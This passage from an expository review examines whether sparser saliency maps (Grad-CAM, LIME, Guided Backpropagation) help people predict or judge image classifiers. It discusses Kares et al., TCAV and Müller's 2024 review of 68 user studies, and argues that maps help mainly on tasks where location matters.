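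People gave the best answers with the least sparse maps, which came from Grad-CAM. Their estimates of the network's accuracy were slightly but significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME or Guided Backpropagation. They were also significantly better at predicting which pictures the network would get right with Grad-CAM than with LIME, but the difference between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation was not significant.

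This is not a fair test of sparsity because Kares and colleagues displayed the maps differently. The Grad-CAM maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, the LIME maps had a faint photograph behind them, and the Guided Backpropagation maps had none. Every participant also saw the original photograph above the map, but those with Guided Backpropagation had to match the marks to it themselves. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the result.

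They also looked at whether, within each group, people made smaller errors on the kinds of object whose maps scored better. The paper's figures show that sparser maps went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. The paper reports the opposite, but a higher Gini index means a sparser map. A rise of 0.1 in the index went with an error 4.6 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation and 1.3 points smaller for LIME. For Grad-CAM, the error was 1.4 points larger, which was not significant.

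Results are similar for two of the methods when concentration is measured by entropy. More concentrated maps were associated with significantly better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and significantly worse ones for Grad-CAM. Perhaps concentration helps when the map consists of fine edges scattered over the image, and hurts when it is a blob that may already leave out part of the object.

The data can't support that finding. Everyone in a group saw the same maps, so sparsity varied across only 12 kinds of object. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between objects. People may have found the network's accuracy easier to guess for some objects, and those objects may happen to have had sparser maps. The researchers also ran 21 of these tests (seven measures for each of three groups), so a few could have been significant by chance.

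The study had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether any of the maps helped. The error rates of 37% to 40% were also high. This type of network labels about 76% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, so if the study's pictures were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 24% of the time.

A different measure might predict people's answers better than the Gini index. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, argue that the shape and organisation of the marks influence how people perceive a map, and that sparsity and entropy don't capture this. Their measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the marked points, to combine how far the marks spread with how well they hold together. On the 100-cell grid, this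 tree would be much shorter for the compact patch of 20 cells than for the 20 scattered ones, although both have a Gini index of 0.80. Human data would be needed to test whether people predict a classifier better from more compact maps.

### Captions, new pictures and wrong labels

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues published an experiment with a particularly clear right answer. It accompanied TCAV, a method that measures how much a network relies on a concept people can name, such as stripes. Some pictures had captions written in them, so a network could use the caption, the rest of the picture, or both. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged whether the caption or the rest of the picture mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

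This result is worrying because few questions seem better suited to a saliency map. The caption and the object were in different places, and the viewer only had to see which place mattered. The maps may have marked both places strongly enough to leave the answer unclear. If so, sparser maps could help, but only if they kept the marks on whichever part the network relied on more. A cut-off that happened to keep the caption's sharp edges would give viewers a clear answer that might be wrong.

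A later experiment suggests that the choice of method can matter a lot for such questions. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, describes work by Achtibat and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether a network had relied on an artefact in its data. Grad-CAM helped them, while people with Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. Here too, the coarser map was better for finding which area the network had used.

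Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict how a classifier would do on new pictures and to write down which features they thought mattered. Müller reports that the maps helped, even when people could already see the classifier's confidence scores. Kares and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that maps are of limited use for such predictions. Both descriptions can be true if the maps helped a little but people still got many predictions wrong.

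In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation With Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave people a different kind of task. Participants had to decide whether a label fitted a picture, so the right answer depended on the picture and not on the classifier. Müller reports that saliency maps didn't help them with everyday objects. People already know what a teapot looks like, so they can judge the label without a map of which parts of the picture influenced the classifier.

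Maps gave no overall benefit on similar breeds of dog, and they made people less accurate on pictures of dogs altered to fool the network. Müller thinks that participants who didn't know the breeds took the map as a reason to agree with the network, even when the network was wrong. This is a particular danger with sparse maps, because a neat mark on a dog's head looks like a good reason for almost any breed to someone who doesn't know the breeds.

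Two other results from the experiment fit this account. Maps of what stands out visually in an image, made without using the network, helped people as much as real saliency maps did. AI experts gained no more from the maps than laypeople, so the problem wasn't a lack of skill in reading them.

### When the marks have to be in the right place

Across the 68 studies, Müller found no simple answer to whether saliency maps improve people's performance. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These counts overlap because many studies found more than one of these results, for instance on different kinds of picture. The counts also give little indication of how large the effects were. Müller included studies regardless of their quality, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

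In most of the studies that deliberately varied the quality of the maps, even large distortions didn't make people perform worse. For example, in a study by Chu and colleagues (2020), people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. If people do as well with a badly distorted map as with a good one, making the good one a little sparser seems unlikely to improve their performance.

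There are exceptions. Ray and colleagues (2019) found that maps people had rated highly improved performance, while poorly rated ones reduced it. In a separate experiment on visual quality control, Müller and colleagues used simulated highlights to point out possible defects. People did worse with misplaced highlights than with none, and misplacement hurt their performance more than any other kind of error the researchers tested. Müller left this experiment out of the 68 because its highlights didn't come from a real network, but older research on visual cues has found the same effect.

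Müller reconciles these results by looking at what each task requires. Someone inspecting a part for defects needs to know where to look, so a highlight in the wrong place draws them away from the defect. Someone estimating an age already knows where the face is. The hard part is turning wrinkles into a number, and even an accurate map doesn't help with that, so a distorted one can be harmless.

The same reasoning fits much of the other evidence. Maps helped people discover that a classifier was classifying dogs by the snow, because the answer was a location in the image. They didn't help with the foxes, where people needed to know what the classifier had detected at that location. Maps also didn't help people recognise everyday objects, because people could already do that without them.

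An experiment can therefore easily underestimate or miss the effect of sparsity. Finding no difference between sparse and dense maps on a task that doesn't depend on location tells researchers almost nothing about sparsity. This makes the many null results in this literature weaker evidence against sparser maps than they seem, though they aren't evidence in favor of sparser maps either.

Blaming the task can explain away too many failures, because it is easy to decide that a task didn't suit saliency maps after seeing them fail. Müller inferred what each task required from its description, and acknowledges that this is open to interpretation. The TCAV experiment is a useful check, because its question was plainly about location and people still did no better than chance. Müller also found mixed results among studies that asked which features of a picture affected a network, which is close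 to what a saliency map is supposed to show. A suitable task is probably necessary for a map to help, but the map must also make the answer clear.

Two studies in the review come closer to testing how much a map should mark when location matters. Puri and colleagues (2019) gave experienced chess players maps that highlighted squares on the board. One kind of map helped the players choose better moves. Two other kinds led to worse moves because they highlighted too few or too many squares. The maps also differed in which squares they highlighted, so the number of highlights can't be the whole explanation, but the result is some evidence against the rule that fewer marks are always better.

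In the other study, by Famiglini and colleagues (2024), radiologists looked for bone fractures. The more experienced ones were more accurate with maps that showed fine detail than with maps that marked broad areas. This is the reverse of the husky result, but it makes sense for the same reason. A fracture can be a thin line, and a blob over the whole joint does little to help an experienced radiologist find it.
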